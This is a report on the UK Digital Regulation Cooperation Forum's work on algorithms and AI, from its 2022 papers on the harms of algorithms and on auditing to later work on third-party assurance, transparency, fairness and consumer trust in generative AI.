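# The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's joint work on algorithms and AI

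## The forum and its 2022 paper on the benefits and harms of algorithms

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary body through which four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law across the economy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, enforces data protection law. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms. The four began to study algorithms together in 2021, and their publications range from two discussion papers in 2022 to papers on AI agents in 2026.

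Each regulator has its own statutory objectives, but a single online service can concern several regulators. When a social network carries an advert for a fraudulent investment scheme, for example, the ICO is concerned with the network's use of personal data to choose who sees the advert, the FCA with the promotion of investments, Ofcom with how the platform protects its users, and the CMA with whether the network dominates the advertising market. The regulators' aims can also conflict. Witnesses to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose report *Digital regulation* (2021) examined the forum, gave the example of encryption, which protects users' privacy but makes children harder to protect.

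The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the forum in July 2020. The FCA took part as an observer before becoming a full member on 1 April 2021, according to the forum's submission to the same inquiry, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum—written evidence (DRG0019)*. The chief executives of the four regulators lead the forum. In October 2021 its secretariat had six full-time posts, filled by employees of the member regulators. The members share the cost equally, according to the DRCF's website. Every year they agree a budget, publish a workplan and report on progress. Under the DRCF's terms of membership, a regulator can leave by giving notice, which lasts three months or until the current workplan ends, whichever is longer.

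### A forum that cannot direct its members

The DRCF does not make decisions that bind its members. Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of technology and innovation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee: "There is no process whereby we can overrule one regulator within the grouping." Each regulator answers to Parliament for its own part in the four regulators' joint work.

The committee had wanted a stronger body since March 2019, when it proposed a Digital Authority with power to instruct regulators to take up particular problems. The DRCF opposed the idea in its evidence of October 2021. Its members argued that a new authority would need the same scarce specialists and would add another institution for everybody to coordinate with. They said it might also make it harder for firms to tell which body was responsible for what. The members conceded that voluntary cooperation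 had limits, and they were discussing with the government whether the law should do more to help them share information and consult one another.

In December 2021 the committee recommended that Parliament put the DRCF on a statutory footing, rename it the Digital Regulation Board and let it resolve conflicts by directing its members. It also recommended adding more regulators and appointing an independent chair who would answer to Parliament. Much of the reasoning came from academic witnesses. Elena Abrusci warned of a power imbalance between the members, who had no independent chair and no procedure for trading off their interests. Andrew Murray of the London School of Economics noted that the forum's workplan dealt with children's rights although the Children's Commissioner was not a member.

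On 28 March 2022, the government rejected the idea of a statutory body with power over regulators. In a response quoted by the House of Lords Library (2022), ministers wrote that such a body might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability". They also objected that it would delegate trade-offs between regulators that they thought the government and the legislature should settle. Lord Parkinson, a minister in the digital department, defended the decision in a Lords debate on 21 July 2022, recorded in Hansard's *Digital Regulation* (2022). He added that regulators' remits were changing too quickly for a new layer of authority, that an informal forum could move faster than a statutory one, and that a wider membership would slow the forum's projects. He instead offered narrower measures, including a duty on the CMA's Digital Markets Unit to consult the forum's other three members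 and the financial authorities at the Bank of England.

Ministers had a fair point about speed, since the forum was at work within months and a statute would have taken years. Their point about accountability is weaker. Parliament can question the ICO and the CMA about their own decisions, but the committee's complaint was that nobody answers for how the four regulators settle disagreements among themselves. The ministers' refusal left that gap open. It also meant that the joint papers the DRCF has published since can inform firms and regulators but cannot oblige any of them to act.

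### The paper of April 2022

The forum's first workplan, for 2021–22, included a project on algorithms, and the forum published two discussion papers on 28 April 2022. One dealt with algorithmic audit. The other, *The benefits and harms of algorithms*, set out where the four regulators' concerns overlapped. A note at the top warned readers not to take the paper's contents as any member's present or future policy.

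The regulators defined algorithmic processing as the processing of data, personal or not, by automated systems. The definition covers machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from examples, and also much simpler statistical models. It also covers how an organisation collects the data and how people act on the results. The definition is deliberately broad. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm based on conventional statistics to decide A-level grades, which English universities use to select students, and a paper confined to AI would have missed it. The drawback is that one term covers uses with little in common, such as a bank's fraud alerts, a translation tool and a film recommendation.

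Staff from the four regulators first held internal workshops and agreed six priorities, such as protecting individuals from harm and promoting effective competition. They then sorted harms and benefits into six areas of shared interest: transparency, fairness, access, resilience, individual autonomy and competition. They treated accountability as fundamental to all six rather than as a separate area. Finally, they sent a summary and a list of questions to academics, civil society, companies, public bodies and consumer groups, and discussed the summary with each of them individually. When the regulators asked which area should come first, transparency drew the most support, with fairness and resilience joint second.

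None of these stages produced new measurements. The regulators drew on their own cases and market studies, academic experiments, surveys and press reports, and did not grade this evidence by strength. A formal decision against a cartel therefore appears alongside a newspaper account of a single fraud. The paper is useful as a record of what worried the four regulators in 2022, but it cannot show how common any of the harms is.

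### Harms and benefits in six areas

The regulators' main worry about transparency was what the ICO calls invisible processing, where an organisation uses people's data without their knowledge. The ICO had taken enforcement action against several credit reference agencies, which hold financial records so that lenders can check applicants. The agencies had also used the data to build marketing products that predicted what people could afford. People who do not know about such a use cannot object to it, correct errors or ask for deletion. (In February 2023 a tribunal ruled largely against the ICO in its case against one of the agencies, Experian.) Algorithms can also make decisions easier to understand. A "counterfactual" tool reruns a decision with different inputs, so that a rejected borrower learns that a higher income or a smaller debt would have secured the loan. The regulators also saw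 a risk in disclosure, because people who know exactly how a system works can game it.

The paper's discussion of fairness includes an algorithm that US healthcare providers used to refer patients to specialist programmes. The algorithm was meant to find the patients at greatest risk. Because databases don't record risk directly, it used each patient's healthcare costs over a year as a proxy. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but black patients had on average lower costs than white patients with the same chronic conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system refers anyone whose care cost more than $6,000. If a white patient's care cost $7,000 and an equally ill black patient's cost $5,000, the system refers only the white patient. Using costs to estimate risk led to systematic discrimination against black patients in access to specialist care.

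An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. Developers often delete sensitive characteristics from their data, a technique known as "fairness through unawareness", but this can fail because other details can reveal them, as a postcode may indicate ethnicity. In the healthcare case, removing every mention of race would not have solved the problem, because the system predicted cost, which was a poor measure of need. A better measure of need would have addressed the problem directly.

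A factor can correlate with a protected group and still be legitimate to use. The size of a car's engine correlates with the driver's gender, but larger engines cost more to replace and are involved in more serious accidents, so an insurer has reason to consider engine size. The DRCF suggested that firms might need guidance on how to tell a legitimate factor from an unfair proxy, but did not try to draw the distinction itself. Among the benefits of algorithms, it noted research into ones that detect bias and trace its causes, but described these tools as still in development.

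The paper also discusses unequal treatment under access, where the harm is that some people never see an opportunity. A 2019 experiment on Facebook by researchers at Northeastern University suggested that some housing adverts reached black and white users at different rates. In another study, researchers found that adverts for careers in science and technology reached fewer women, which they attributed partly to price. The delivery system minimised cost, and advertising to women costs more because advertisers see them as more likely to buy. As with the hospital referrals, a commercially sensible target led to an unequal result. Algorithms may also widen access by helping lenders assess people with little credit history whom conventional scoring leaves out.

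In discussing resilience, the regulators considered both attacks on algorithms and attacks that use them. In a hypothetical example of the first, a criminal corrupts the data used to train a bank's fraud detector so that it misses certain thefts. As an example of the second, fraudsters reportedly used an algorithm in 2019 to imitate the voice of a senior executive at a German energy company and obtained several hundred thousand pounds from its UK subsidiary. Banks and platforms use similar techniques to block fraudulent payments, detect money laundering and recognise synthetic voices and images.

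Individual autonomy here means people's control over what they buy, read and believe. The CMA had studied how firms design the screens on which customers make choices, and had found that some designs exploit known biases, such as the tendency to accept a preselected option. Some websites display potentially misleading messages that stock or time is running out. Personalisation can also help users, for example by letting them filter their recommendations or by enlarging text for someone who is partially sighted. An outsider often cannot tell from the screen whose interest a design serves.

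The paper's firmest evidence is a competition case. Trod and GB Eye, which sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK website, agreed not to undercut each other, and each configured automated repricing software to carry out the agreement. Such software strengthens a cartel because it detects cheating quickly and responds immediately, leaving a partner little to gain from it. The CMA's decision established that algorithms can execute a human conspiracy. The regulators also raised the more troubling possibility that pricing systems might learn to collude without any agreement between their owners, but they cited only expert concern for this, not a case. They weighed these risks against the benefits of search engines and price comparison sites, which help small sellers find customers and help customers find lower prices. They also repeated a consultancy's prediction that AI could add 22% to the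 UK economy by 2030, which is not evidence of benefits already achieved.

### The takeaways, and the human in the loop

The DRCF drew six conclusions. Algorithms bring many benefits, which responsible innovation can increase. Harms may be deliberate or accidental, and the regulators thought that much of the damage comes from users who do not understand their systems. Organisations that buy algorithms often know little about their origins and limits, which audits might help to correct. Accountability suffers when people cannot see that an algorithm is being used. For example, an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to challenge the decision. Keeping a human in the loop is not a foolproof safeguard. Finally, the regulators concluded that their own understanding of the risks was incomplete.

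The point about human oversight has the widest consequences, because many organisations rely on a human reviewer as their main protection. Reviewers are expected to use common sense and knowledge of the context to notice when software has mistaken a joke for hate speech or an ordinary payment for fraud, but researchers who study how people work with computers have found several ways this can fail. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a recommendation without really examining it, and they may be distracted. They may also misread the output. For example, a facial recognition system can attach different measures of accuracy to a match, and an operator who confuses them will trust the match too much or too little. A reviewer who defers to the software catches almost none of its errors and so adds little protection. The regulators gave no figures for how often this happens.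 They recommended more research and wider controls, such as formal approval of new systems and regular accuracy tests once a system is live.

The law the paper describes on this point has since changed. In 2022, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) restricted decisions made by software alone that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract, another law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make these decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, but they must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain on decisions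 that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, which makes the DRCF's warning more relevant than it was in 2022. A clerk who approves whatever the software proposes does not obviously meet that test, so a firm cannot avoid the safeguards simply by adding one. For ordinary personal data, much of the protection now comes after the decision, when someone complains and a person reviews it, and that review can also be affected by automation bias.

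### What respondents made of it

The DRCF published a call for input with the two papers, open until 8 June 2022. According to its summary, it received 31 responses, of which 16% came from private individuals, 26% from private firms and 58% from other organisations, including civil society groups. Just under half of the respondents commented on both papers. Twenty-three organisations agreed to be named, among them Meta, Microsoft, the BBC, the consumer group Which?, the Trades Union Congress and the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation. The respondents were too few and self-selected to represent public opinion, but they included most of the organised interests in the subject, from platforms and insurers to unions.

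Most respondents welcomed the paper and thought it had captured the most pressing issues. Many agreed with the regulators about the human in the loop. One went further than the regulators, arguing that human involvement in identity checks might increase bias and inaccuracy and slow the service down. A large number worried about algorithms that organisations buy "off the shelf", where supplier and buyer may each assume that the other is responsible for any harm.

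Several respondents asked the DRCF to also consider the effects of algorithms on workers, health and the environment, and suggested closer work with bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work. Earlier stakeholders had raised the environment, and the paper included an estimate that training one large language model emitted about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, but the regulators left the subject outside the six areas. The paper covered employment even less. These omissions arose because the priorities came from workshops among four regulators, none of which mainly regulates labour or the environment.

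The sharpest factual dispute concerned polarisation. The paper had suggested that social media recommendation systems, which show people more of what already engages them, may drive political views apart. Several respondents shared the concern and singled out emotionally charged content. One rejected the idea that algorithms were an unambiguous driver of polarisation and pointed to other media as a probable cause. The DRCF offered only a brief response. In a footnote, it said that a study of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues, which its companion paper had cited, gave "a more nuanced picture". This partial concession was justified, because the regulators had supported the original passage with a magazine article about Facebook and had cited no study there that separated the effect of algorithms from that of other media.

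Respondents also disagreed about what openness can achieve. Some wanted people to have more control over their data and their news feeds. Others thought the regulators overstated the public's ability to protect itself, and that short explanations at the right moment would help more than long disclosures. Some proposed a single route for complaints about algorithms, so that people would not have to work out which regulator to approach. The most common request came from organisations that wanted help understanding what the law required of them when they built or used an algorithm, particularly where two regimes overlapped or seemed to conflict.

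The DRCF responded with a three-part project for 2022–23. Two parts were on audit. The other was to address the complaint about off-the-shelf systems by examining how buyers could learn more about a product's strengths and limits before buying it, with content moderation and age verification software as possible test cases.

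## The 2022 paper on auditing algorithms and what followed

The two audit projects grew out of the DRCF's second paper of April 2022, *Auditing algorithms*. The paper starts from the premise that the developer of an algorithm usually knows more about it than the organisation that deploys it, which in turn knows more than its customers or its regulator. Suppose a supermarket uses cameras to estimate whether someone buying alcohol is old enough. The managers need to know that the system is accurate and does not treat some groups worse than others, because unequal treatment could breach the Equality Act 2010. Customers may want the same assurance, but nobody can get it by watching the system in use. In an audit, a specialist examines the system and reports to people who cannot examine it themselves.

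The regulators used "audit" for any assessment of an algorithmic system, whether by the firm's own staff, an outside company or a regulator. They accepted that there were other remedies, such as legally requiring firms to disclose more or to pass a review before launching a system.

### What the regulators can inspect

The four regulators can compel firms to provide information that other auditors have to ask for. The CMA can demand data and code when it investigates a firm or studies a market, and can require individuals to attend interviews. The FCA can demand similar information, and under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 it can make a firm pay for an independent report by a "skilled person". Data protection law allows the ICO to carry out off-site checks, on-site tests and interviews. In 2022, Ofcom was still waiting for the Online Safety Bill, which would give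 it a specific power to audit platforms.

These powers have since grown through the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The second Act lets the CMA enforce consumer law directly, with penalties of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover, according to the DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced AI models for the government, has no such powers. It depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

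Staff is the scarcer resource for the four regulators. Some of the experts they consulted doubted that regulators could ever audit enough systems themselves, so much of the 2022 paper is about outside auditors.

### Governance, empirical and technical audits

A governance audit examines an organisation's policies and records, such as its risk assessments and its rules for human review. The auditor needs documents and interviews but may not need the code. This kind of audit may not detect a system that makes bad decisions if the firm's paperwork is exemplary.

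An empirical audit measures what a system does by comparing its inputs with its outputs. It is the only one of the three types that an outsider can do without the firm's cooperation. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, created simulated users to find out whether children were seeing gambling adverts online. An empirical audit can show that something is wrong, but generally not why, so the regulators suggested it as a first step before a deeper inspection.

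A technical audit looks at a system's training data, its source code and the goal the developers set for it. Australia's competition regulator, for example, inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that the rankings favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions. Technical audits take the most time and expertise, and the auditor needs the firm's consent or legal powers. Even then, a test environment may not reproduce the conditions in which the system runs.

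The paper applies all three types of audit to a system that moderates hate speech on a platform. A governance auditor would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the legal one, and check which posts the software removes automatically and which it sends to a person. In the empirical audit, simulated users would post harmful, harmless and ambiguous material to test whether the system treats each correctly. A technical auditor would study the system's training examples and the measure of success its developers chose. If the empirical audit showed that the system was deleting harmless jokes, the technical audit might trace the fault to the training examples, and the governance audit might show why no reviewer had corrected it.

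The CMA combined the three approaches in its Google Privacy Sandbox case. Third-party cookies let advertisers track people across websites, and Google planned to replace them in its Chrome browser with its own tools. The CMA feared that rival advertising businesses would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it. In February 2022 it accepted formal commitments from Google. Under these, a monitoring trustee would check Google's internal processes, including how it separated data and recorded its design decisions. Other companies would try the tools in real conditions and measure effects such as changes in publishers' revenue. Functional tests would show whether each tool worked as intended.

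The case ended because Google changed its plans. In July 2024 it decided to let users choose whether to keep the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea too and left them in place. The CMA (2025) released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, since its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies. All 15 respondents to its consultation had objected, some because Google might change its plans again, but the CMA saw no evidence that Google intended to. The tests affected the outcome by indicating that publishers would earn materially less with Google's tools than with cookies, which helped persuade the CMA that the tools would have little effect on competition while cookies remained. The case shows that a regulator can run all three audits on a very large firm, but not whether the audits would have protected Google's rivals if Google had removed the cookies.

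### Why a system can pass an audit and still cause harm

An audit describes a system at one moment and in one use. Developers may retrain a model weekly or even daily, after which the earlier results may no longer hold. Some models also retrain on each user's device, so different people end up with different versions. Auditors also cannot test every possible input. The regulators concluded that certificates might need an expiry date and should apply only to the use the auditor had examined.

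An audit with a narrow scope can also mislead. HireVue, a US company that sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the audit firm ORCAA to review its product and then announced that the audit had found no bias. According to press reports that the DRCF cited, the two companies had agreed to examine only one use, and the audit did not cover assessments that analysed candidates' faces. The announcement could lead readers to think the auditors had cleared the whole product.

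Pymetrics, another recruitment software company, worked with researchers at Northeastern University, who secured the right to report publicly. The researchers found that its algorithms were not completely free of bias but met the "four-fifths" guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this guideline, as the DRCF described it in 2022, a hiring process has an adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 100 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, and 36 divided by 50 is 72%, so the software fails. If it had shortlisted 42 women, the ratio would be 84% and it would pass, although women would still be less likely than men to be shortlisted.

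Auditors can also disagree about what fairness means. US courts used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared each prediction with what happened over the following two years. It argued that the tool was biased because it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

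Northpointe and ProPublica can both be right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to reoffend. The tool flags 50 people in group A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in group B, of whom 16 reoffend. Its flags are correct 80% of the time in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard. But among the people who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 10 out of 50 in group A (20%) and only 4 out of 80 in group B (5%), so it fails ProPublica's. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet every such standard at once. An auditor therefore has to judge which errors matter most, and choose a standard accordingly, before deciding whether a tool passes.

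### What practitioners told the regulators

The regulators interviewed 14 experts from universities, start-ups, civil society and government about the state of auditing. They also held two workshops with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. One was for industry and the other was for academics and civil society. The interviews and workshops are reasonable evidence of what practitioners found difficult in 2022, but the sample is too small to show how often audits go wrong.

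The most basic complaint was the lack of agreed standards. Anyone could set up as an auditor, and participants feared a "wild west". Existing standards were often too vague to test a system against, and the regulators accepted that an audit without common standards can offer advice but not assurance.

Researchers had particular trouble gaining access. Academics at New York University who studied political disinformation on Facebook received legal threats in 2020, and the company disabled their accounts the following year. Participants also complained that firms used trade secrecy to keep auditors out. Some clients could not document their own systems because they had downloaded code from the internet without recording where it came from.

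Even a successful audit might change little. Someone who learns that a CV-screening program treated her unfairly may have no clear way to challenge the result. An auditor who depends on a client's fees also has a reason not to find fault. The regulators compared this conflict of interest with that of the credit rating agencies before the financial crash of 2007–08. Some experts expected large technology companies and the four biggest accountancy firms to dominate the auditing market.

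### Six hypotheses about the regulators' role

The regulators published six hypotheses, each about what "some regulators" might do, and asked for comments without committing to a solution. The table gives the drawback they saw in each hypothesis and the DRCF's summary of the reaction.

| Hypothesis | Drawback the regulators saw | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| H1: explain how external audits can support regulation | Firms might have less freedom to devise their own methods, and sometimes only a court can decide whether a firm has complied | General agreement. One respondent doubted that firms would audit without a push from regulators |
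| H2: issue guidance on how third parties should audit | Guidance may be too general, and regulators must keep adapting it to new harms | General agreement, with warnings about the burden on firms |
| H3: help standards bodies turn legal requirements into tests | Some requirements do not reduce to a test | Support, but several thought firms could cheat, for example by adjusting the test data |
| H4: create secure channels for auditors and the public to share information with regulators | The information may be poor or opaque | Some support, but many objected because of data breaches and commercial secrets |
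| H5: accredit auditors | Without rules on openness, accreditation could weaken accountability | Mixed account, discussed below |
| H6: expand sandboxes, where firms test systems under a regulator's supervision | Firms may have to approach several regulators if the sandboxes are not joined up | Positive, provided that sandboxes are cheap and easy to use |

The DRCF gave two different impressions of the responses on accreditation. In its opening summary, it stressed that several respondents saw difficulties, including high costs for regulators and disproportionate burdens on audit firms. In the detailed section on H5, it called respondents "generally positive" and did not mention those costs. Respondents could have favoured accreditation while expecting it to be expensive, but without a count, the strength of the opposition is unclear. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the algorithm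 auditing field, also recommended formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. It further recommended a legal requirement to disclose key audit findings, which would partly address the regulators' own concern about H5.

### What the regulators published next

The forum's project on procurement led to *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, published in March 2023, which drew on two workshops with 23 sellers and buyers. Some buyers knew so little that they asked sellers, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Sellers accused competitors of quoting only their most flattering results. A company could, for instance, test age-estimation software on photographs taken in ideal conditions, or leave out groups of people whom the software often misjudged. Several sellers and buyers wanted the regulators to explore independent audits, which would make products easier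 to compare. But a seller has little reason to pay for an audit if its competitors do not.

In *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, Sanchez-Graells drew a harsher conclusion than the regulators did. He thought the evidence showed that public and private organisations were buying AI they did not understand and could not monitor. He acknowledged that the sample was small, but considered the findings worrying enough to justify much stronger measures than the government was then proposing.

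Less is on record about the regulators' own audit skills. The DRCF held the internal workshops it had promised on which methods work in which contexts. It had also promised to publish a summary in early 2023. *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems*, a DRCF article from September 2023, covers some of the same material. It reports that Ofcom employed nearly 50 specialists in data science and machine learning and had tried out a method for assessing age-estimation models. The ICO, CMA and FCA had also built specialist teams. The article contains no findings about which audit methods had worked.

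It also announced research into the third-party audit market, which led to the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). By then the regulators preferred the term "assurance", which covers any way of measuring and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. The companies they interviewed described many of the problems that experts had raised in 2022, including inconsistent standards, poor access to clients' systems and a shortage of skilled staff. They also warned that standards without enforceable rules reduce assurance to box-ticking. Demand for their services increasingly came from foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act. The companies were not yet ready to offer assurance for the UK's own online safety and digital markets regimes.

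The companies wanted regulators to stimulate demand for audits, but New York City's experience suggests that a legal requirement may not be enough. The city requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. After interviewing 17 practitioners and experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the law had failed to create a robust audit market. The institute could identify only about 20 employers that had completed and published an audit.

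In January 2025 the four regulators explained where third-party assurance might help firms comply with each regulator's rules, which partly addressed H1. Ofcom's guidance suggests that online services consider external assessments when they assess the risks on their platforms. The ICO looks for evidence of external audits when it carries out its own, and has sometimes asked firms to commission one during an investigation. The CMA and FCA were more general, though the FCA stressed that firms remain responsible for compliance. The DRCF presented third-party assurance as something that can support a firm's case but does not prove that the firm has obeyed the law.

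### UK policy on third-party assurance in 2025 and 2026

The larger decisions about the audit market have since passed to the UK government. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, estimated that 524 companies offered AI assurance in the UK and that the market contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Officials considered three ways to raise quality: qualifications for individual practitioners, certificates for audit methods and accreditation for audit firms. They chose to start with individuals because they judged the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two. The government therefore put off the general accreditation of auditors proposed in H5. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

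UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing a narrower accreditation scheme for organisations that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification is closest to a governance audit, because it concerns how a firm manages its AI and does not establish that a particular algorithm is accurate or fair.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to prepare for an assurance profession (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it for an initial year. The other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but none of the four DRCF regulators. The consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills practitioners need and map the information they require from clients. All three tasks were still under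 way in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). That month, the National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence on which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026).

This programme addresses several of the faults that practitioners described in 2022, particularly the lack of standards, skills and access. It does less about auditors' dependence on their clients' fees, which is not among the four barriers the roadmap is meant to remove. The code of ethics could include rules on independence, but auditors will not have to sign it.

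## Joint work on transparency and consumer trust in generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Policy, technical and economics staff from the four regulators met to discuss it in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. According to the DRCF's *Maximising the benefits of Generative AI for the digital economy* (2023), they thought that many of its risks resembled those of older, simpler AI, but that more powerful tools could make these risks more severe.

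The regulators named no risk as wholly new. The closest was Ofcom's concern that people would use the tools to generate child abuse or terrorist material, which a system that only ranks or sorts content cannot create. The CMA asked whether the cost of data and computing power would keep new developers out, a familiar question about digital markets. The ICO's questions about personal data and the FCA's about consumer protection also predated the technology.

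The regulators called it a misconception that generative AI was unregulated in the UK. Data protection law applies whenever someone uses personal data to build or run a model, and firms may not mislead consumers, even when a model generates the false statement. The regulators also listed open questions, including whether firms knew which rules applied to them and how to fill any gaps in the law. People cannot use their rights if they do not know that AI was involved, so transparency, one of the six areas of the 2022 paper, became a main subject of the joint work.

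### Who must tell what to whom

In August 2024 the four regulators compared their rules on transparency with those of the energy regulator Ofgem, the Bank of England and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The DRCF's *AI Transparency* (2024) defines transparency as telling users and others affected by a service whether and how it uses AI. The rules involve both the companies that make models, called developers, and those that offer them to customers as part of a service, called deployers.

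| Regulator | Who informs whom | About what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Any organisation informs the people whose personal data it uses | How and why it uses the data, from collection and training to deployment | Data protection law |
| CMA | Businesses inform consumers | Whatever they need to understand a choice, which may include the use of AI and its limits | Consumer law |
| CMA | Developers inform deployers, and deployers inform users | The risks and limits of foundation models, the large models on which other firms build products | A CMA principle, not a law |
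| FCA | Financial firms inform retail customers | What they need for timely and properly informed decisions | The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers |
| Ofcom | Certain online services inform the public, and inform Ofcom when it asks | Whatever Ofcom specifies, which may include how their algorithms work | Online Safety Act 2023 |

In 2024, the DRCF cited consumer protection regulations from 2008, which the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since replaced. The Act also bans misleading statements and omissions.

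Suppose a bank offers a chatbot built on another company's model, and a customer asks it whether to use her savings to pay off a loan. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank must act in good faith and give her the information she needs to decide. If the chatbot fails to mention a large early repayment charge, labelling the chatbot an "AI assistant" will not make up for that. Leaving out the charge could also be a misleading omission under consumer law. According to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), Karen Croxson of the CMA told a parliamentary event in June 2026 that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do.

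If the chatbot accesses the customer's account, the bank must also tell her how and why it uses her data. The developer has separate duties if it trained the model on personal data, and these may extend to people who have never used the bank. If the chatbot refused her an overdraft without meaningful human involvement, the 2025 safeguards on automated decisions would also apply.

Ofcom would probably have no role, because a bank's assistant is neither a search engine nor a place where users share content. It might have a role with the developer's own public chatbot if that chatbot provides live internet search results. The DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) explains that such a tool could count as a search service under the Online Safety Act.

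One clear notice could satisfy much of what the ICO, the CMA and the FCA expect if it told customers that they were using AI, that its answers might be wrong and what would happen to their data. But data protection law covers anyone whose data the companies use, including people who aren't customers, while consumer law and the Consumer Duty protect customers even if the chatbot uses no personal data. Disclosure requirements are weakest between the developer and the bank. The bank is responsible to its customers for the chatbot's mistakes, but the DRCF's only basis for expecting the developer to tell the bank about the model's weaknesses was the CMA's non-binding principle.

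Firms had already raised this problem with the regulators at a virtual roundtable in January 2024, which the DRCF (2024) summarised that May. The 21 companies that attended were using generative AI for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, answering customers and classifying malicious content. Many had started with uses that involved little contact with customers. They could not afford to develop foundation models, so they depended on other companies' models. They strongly supported guidance on how developers and adopters should share information about training data, risk assessments and performance. The October 2024 article restated the CMA's principle but did not include this practical advice.

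The companies' precautions, such as trying to provoke harmful outputs before launch, resembled those that buyers and sellers had described in the forum's earlier work on procurement. Only 21 firms took part in the roundtable, and all were describing their own conduct to regulators, so it is better evidence of what adopters wanted than of how carefully most of them behave.

### Different meanings of fairness

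The four regulators had examined fairness with the EHRC before they turned to transparency, and the DRCF published their article, *Fairness in AI*, in April 2024. Fairness was one of five principles the government had asked regulators to apply to AI within their own remits, and each regulator understood it differently.

If the bank's chatbot also recommends savings accounts, the EHRC would consider whether its advice disadvantages people because of a characteristic protected by the Equality Act, such as race or sex. For the ICO, fairness depends on whether customers would reasonably expect the bank to use their data in this way, and whether the effects on them are justified. The FCA expects the bank to avoid foreseeable harm and to support vulnerable customers. The CMA's concerns include fair competition, so it might object if a chatbot that claimed to compare the whole market favoured the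 bank's own accounts. Ofcom has no direct power over fairness in AI. Its fairness framework is non-statutory and covers broadband, phone and pay-TV services.

The bank can generally meet its transparency duties by telling people more, but its fairness duties are harder to combine. For example, to find out whether the chatbot disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which data protection law specially restricts. The regulators also noted that fairness sometimes means equal outcomes and sometimes equal treatment, even if outcomes differ. They did not say how a firm should choose, but promised to examine individual cases. At the forum's 2026 conference on responsible AI, Melanie Dawes, the head of Ofcom and chair of the DRCF, acknowledged the danger that no regulator would deal with some problems, according to Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026*.

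### How consumers decide whether to trust generative AI

The FCA and CMA commissioned the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy to study how consumers understood generative AI and whether they would use it for financial or debt advice. The company reviewed existing evidence and then spoke to 45 people through an online community, focus groups and interviews. The DRCF published the report, *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI*, in July 2024.

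Few participants knew how the technology worked, so they judged it by what the researchers called "signifiers". They trusted a tool more if it came from a well-known company, did a familiar task, asked for little personal data, cited its sources or appeared to have a human checking it. Sources reassured people even if they did not check them. The researchers cautioned that these signifiers might not be reliable. A famous bank's chatbot can still be wrong, and a human checker can miss the mistake. Reliance on brands could also keep new firms out of the market, which is a concern for the CMA.

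Participants generally assumed that financial uses of generative AI were regulated, because they knew finance was heavily regulated. They expected the company offering the tool to put things right if something went wrong, and some expected it to refund their losses. Their trust rose when the researchers showed them notices confirming that regulation was in place. Warnings that they would be responsible for their own decisions made them pause and think about checking the tool's answer elsewhere.

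A study like this can reveal how people reason, including assumptions that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, but not how common that reasoning is. The participants were also responding to imaginary cases, so their answers do not establish that a warning would change what they did with real money. To test that, researchers would have to show the warning to randomly chosen users and compare their behaviour with that of other users.

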